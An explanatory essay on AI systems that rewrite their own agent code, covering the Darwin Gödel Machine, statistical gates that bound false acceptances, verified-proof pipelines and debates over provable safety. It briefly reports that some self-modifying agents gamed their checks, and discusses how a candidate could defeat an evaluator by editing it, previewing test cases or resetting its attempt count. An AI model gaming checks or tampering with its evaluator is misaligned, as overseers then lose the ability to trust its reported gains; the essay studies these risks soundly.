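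The language models stayed the same, so the system improved only the program around them. For instance, it added finer editing tools and a step that makes several attempts at a task and chooses the best. After 80 cycles, its score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

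An agent doesn't have to be an improvement to enter the archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a gate that required progress at every step would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they removed the archive and always built on the latest version. Results were also worse when the original agent made all the changes.

Part of the measured gain comes from selection, because picking the top scorer favours agents that happen to suit the tasks used for picking. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose by 24 percentage points, from 14 to 38 per cent, but on the whole benchmark it rose by only 16.5. Chance could also easily explain a single step of 3 points, though not a gain of 30, since the score of an agent that solves half of 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

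Tests on other tasks and models are better evidence. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench brought a small gain, from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some versions gamed their checks instead of doing what the checks were meant to measure.

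Several successors keep the tests and change how the system uses them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants, because a mediocre agent may have excellent ones. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew this performance exactly could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate it from the descendants it has tested. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which adds a reviewer that gives an early verdict and evolves along with the coding agent. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), AIDE², a system that improves AI research agents, keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent.

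Their scores don't form a reliable ranking. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 78.3 per cent for a later system, but the two used different language models. A better model raises the score regardless of how well the self-improvement works.

### Measuring the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine explicitly assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself, since changing its own program is a coding task. Getting better at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would probably not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

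In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the part of the program that proposes changes editable too, and they measured its skill separately. They gave this part, the improver, a starting agent and 50 attempts to produce better ones, and did not let it change itself during those attempts. Its score was how much the best agent it produced improved on the starting agent, measured on tasks not used to select that best agent.

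When the original improver produced agents to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, its median gain was zero. Improvers that had evolved on two other tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot, made substantial gains on the grading task. In a further test, nearly all of the benefit came from the improver rather than the agent that came with it. This is direct evidence that a system can improve its own ability to improve, though on a modest scale. The starting agent scored zero at grading only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so an improver gained something just by fixing the format.

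The comparison with human engineering is less clear. The new system reached a median of 71 per cent over five runs at predicting acceptance decisions, while a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant. *Hyperagents* also states that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that even the most sophisticated of these systems depend on benchmarks and criteria that people designed. They report that without such outside feedback, language models often make their answers worse by revising them.

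### A budget for errors

A benchmark score alone does not limit how often a system accepts a change that is no improvement. An ordinary statistical test does, but the chance of accepting at least one such change grows with the number tested. If the test accepts a useless change 5 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly accept at least one of 100 useless changes.

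In the Statistical Gödel Machine, Wu and colleagues instead fix the total chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement, and divide it among all the candidates the system will ever test. With a total of 0.05, the k-th candidate may receive

0.05 ÷ (k × (k + 1)),

which is 0.025 for the first, about 0.0083 for the second and 0.0042 for the third. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K shares add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(K + 1)). The sum never reaches 0.05, however many candidates follow. A rejected candidate uses up its share too.

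To test a new name-matching network, the system could give both networks the same fresh queries and count only those that exactly one of them gets right. If the new network is no better, each of these queries favours it with a probability of at most one half, like the toss of a coin. With 20 such queries, the gate would require these results:

| Candidate | Permitted chance of error | Queries out of 20 that must favour the new network |
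|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 15 |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 16 |
| 3rd | 0.0042 | 17 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 18 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 20 |
| 1,000th | 0.00000005 | impossible |

The thousandth candidate would need 25 queries in its favour and none against. In a related result, Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a limit on how strong the evidence for each candidate can be, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even if the system runs forever.

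Small gains take many comparisons to confirm. By their formula for a simple version of the test, about 2,400 comparisons are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting a first candidate that is 10 percentage points better. The figure for a gain of 1 point is about 236,000.

In the main simulation, a program for approximating integrals chose how finely to divide the interval. Each of the 2,000 runs included 40 proposed changes. When the program accepted any change that looked better in eight trial cases, 76.5 per cent of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. No run did so with the error budget, and the final program solved 77.7 per cent of its tasks instead of 75.8 per cent, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5 per cent significance test of each candidate on fresh cases also made no errors and needed slightly fewer comparisons, so the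 experiment supports testing on fresh cases more than it supports the error budget.

In a second set of simulations, the budget did reduce errors. At most 0.2 per cent of runs adopted a change that was no improvement, compared with 3 to 4 per cent under the ordinary test. But nearly all the changes avoided would have had no effect, and the budget also missed useful changes, so final performance was lower in all four settings. An operator would accept that loss only if a wrong change could do serious harm.

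Wu and colleagues also applied the method to a real image classifier. The first candidate, which had trained further at a lower learning rate, correctly classified 3,941 test draws that the old network got wrong, and misclassified 954 that the old network got right. The gate accepted it. The second candidate had looked 0.43 points better during development, but in the fresh test it was right on 401 of the draws where only one network was right, and the old network on 405, so the gate kept the old network. On 12,804 images not used in either decision, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. One run with two decisions is too little to show whether the error rate holds over a long series. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count two earlier results, on small images and a simulated moon landing, as certified.

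### What the certificate covers

The first certificate in that run covers only the accuracy of one finished network on a pool of 49,968 images. It doesn't extend to photographs from other sources, or show that the lower learning rate would help another network, or even the same one trained with different random choices. To certify the training method, Wu and colleagues would have to compare fresh training runs instead of single images. The 25,000 image comparisons took about half a minute on one graphics card, but a single training run took 23 minutes, so 25,000 pairs of runs would take more than two years.

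Unlike the Gödel machine's target theorem, the certificate doesn't cover how a change affects later changes. The guarantee also assumes that the system can't alter the test, see the test cases in advance or restart the count of candidates. A change to any of these needs a separate justification.

### Checking answers and checking improvers

A system can have a perfect check for every answer and still have only benchmarks for judging changes to itself. Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2026), in *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification*, studied AI systems that write proofs in Lean and verified programs in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. The verifier accepts or rejects each output. Another AI agent edits the procedure for producing outputs, for example how it looks up lemmas or how often it retries, and keeps an edit if the edited procedure does well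 on development problems.

Of 79 edits examined from five such runs on Lean problems, 27 made the procedure solve fewer problems than before. The verifier could not have prevented this, because it checks whether each proof is valid, not how many proofs the procedure finds.

One illustration in the paper shows how an agent can go round in circles. A proof fails for lack of a lemma, so the agent raises the number of lemmas it retrieves to 20. The text then becomes too long for the model, so it lowers the number to 15, and a needed lemma goes missing again. The real fault is that the retrieval ranks useful lemmas too low. Jiang and colleagues therefore made the agent test its explanation of a recurring failure before editing anything. With 24 hours for each run, the results on unseen problems were these:

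| Version of the procedure | Lean problems solved | Verus problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 14.8% |
| After ordinary self-improvement | 49.4% | 33.4% |
| After self-improvement with tested explanations | 71.2% | 59.2% |

Each average comes from three runs, and the gaps between the averages are much larger than the variation between runs. This is strong evidence that the procedure got better at solving problems of this kind, although every proof in the experiment was about a problem rather than the procedure itself.

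*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* analyses the difference more generally. When the task is to check an answer, the answer stays fixed, and repeating an unreliable check can help. Suppose a check wrongly accepts a certain false answer 25 per cent of the time. If the system runs the check three times independently and follows the majority, the chance of acceptance falls to about 16 per cent. If it accepts the answer as soon as one check passes, the chance rises to about 58 per cent.

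For a proposed successor, repetition removes only the error that comes from having too few test cases. The paper's rule is to accept a successor only if its average gain over m fresh comparisons exceeds

τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) ÷ m).

Here τ is the gain the operator wants, δ is the permitted chance of error, and b is an allowance for the difference between the test and actual use. With 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 9.6 percentage points. If the test may overstate the real gain by 5 points, a successor must score more than 14.6 points higher before the gate can accept it as any better in use. A million comparisons would reduce the 9.6 to 0.3 but leave the 5 unchanged. The comparisons can't measure b, because they all come from the test. If the test consistently favours a harmful change, more comparisons only strengthen the evidence for accepting it.

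Each candidate needs fresh test cases, even if the test is kept secret, because the gate's rejections reveal information about the test. Suppose the hidden test is one of ten tasks, chosen once at random, and each of ten candidates can solve a different one. The first candidate has a 1 in 10 chance of passing. If the first nine fail, the tenth is certain to pass, although it is no better than the others.

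On a benchmark that limits attempts, a score can also rise either because the agent needs fewer attempts or because it can solve more tasks. In an experiment with small logic programs, the paper compares an agent that tries repairs in a fixed order with one that uses the verifier's counterexamples to skip hopeless repairs. The second needs about 10 verifier calls instead of 1,094, but given enough time both solve the same 2,187 tasks. By contrast, letting the agent edit more parts of the program raises the number of solvable tasks from 81 to 2,187.

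### How a laboratory measures itself

Anthropic's best-known measurement of this kind involves the easier sort of change. In the task described at the beginning, Claude models speed up the code that trains a small AI model, by about 52 times on average in April 2026. Because the goal is a faster version of an existing program, a proof that the two versions are equivalent up to rounding is conceivable, but Anthropic relies on correctness checks and timing. Faster training code saves money and time, but the speedup doesn't show whether the trained model is better.

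A newer measure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. It rose from below 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so part of the rise could be due to newer models rating such work more generously. The index also measures who leads the work, not how good the results are, so a laboratory could score 100 per cent even if its models had stopped improving. Both measurements are self-reported, and neither comes with a proof.

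### The dispute over guarantees for whole AI systems

Some researchers consider this kind of evidence inadequate for very capable systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They reasoned that a system can't do what is mathematically impossible, however intelligent it is, and that a simple checker can examine its proofs.

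They propose using a neural network to discover a method, which other tools would extract as ordinary code and verify, rather than proving theorems about billions of weights directly. Suppose a network learns to find numbers in sorted lists, and an analysis of its weights shows that it halves the range at each step. The system could then discard the network and install binary search with the proofs from earlier sections. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, tried this on small networks that had learned 62 simple algorithmic tasks, and automatically produced working Python programs for 32 of the tasks. It is much less clear that a network for matching misspelt names, let alone a language model, contains a program short enough to extract.

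*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a more general scheme with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it does. For the customer lookup, the world model might describe how callers misspell names, and the specification might allow at most one call in a million to reveal another customer's balance.

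Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof is about the model, and that nobody can model the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, in enough detail. Even with perfect knowledge of physical laws, modeling them would require measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. The lookup has the same weakness on a small scale. If callers switch to speech recognition software that garbles names in new ways, the theorem remains true but no longer describes the calls.

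Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be inexact. It can assign probabilities or allow for a range of possibilities, and a system can switch to a simpler backup when its observations no longer fit the model. These measures help with doubts the designer has foreseen, but the model could also be wrong in unforeseen ways. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million if the model is adequate, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it isn't. The overall chance could then be as high as about 1 per cent, ten thousand times the proven figure. A better model or a working backup could greatly reduce this risk, but improving the proof would barely affect it.

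Dickson's objection therefore seems right about guarantees that an AI system will do no harm in the world, but it is weaker where the specification concerns only software. The statistical gate works only if a candidate can't edit the evaluator, read the test cases before it is tested or reset the count of attempts. These conditions concern programs and access rights, and engineers could prove that they hold with existing methods, given the usual assumptions about the hardware. The weights could then change as often as the evidence allows, while the code that evaluates them remains formally verified.
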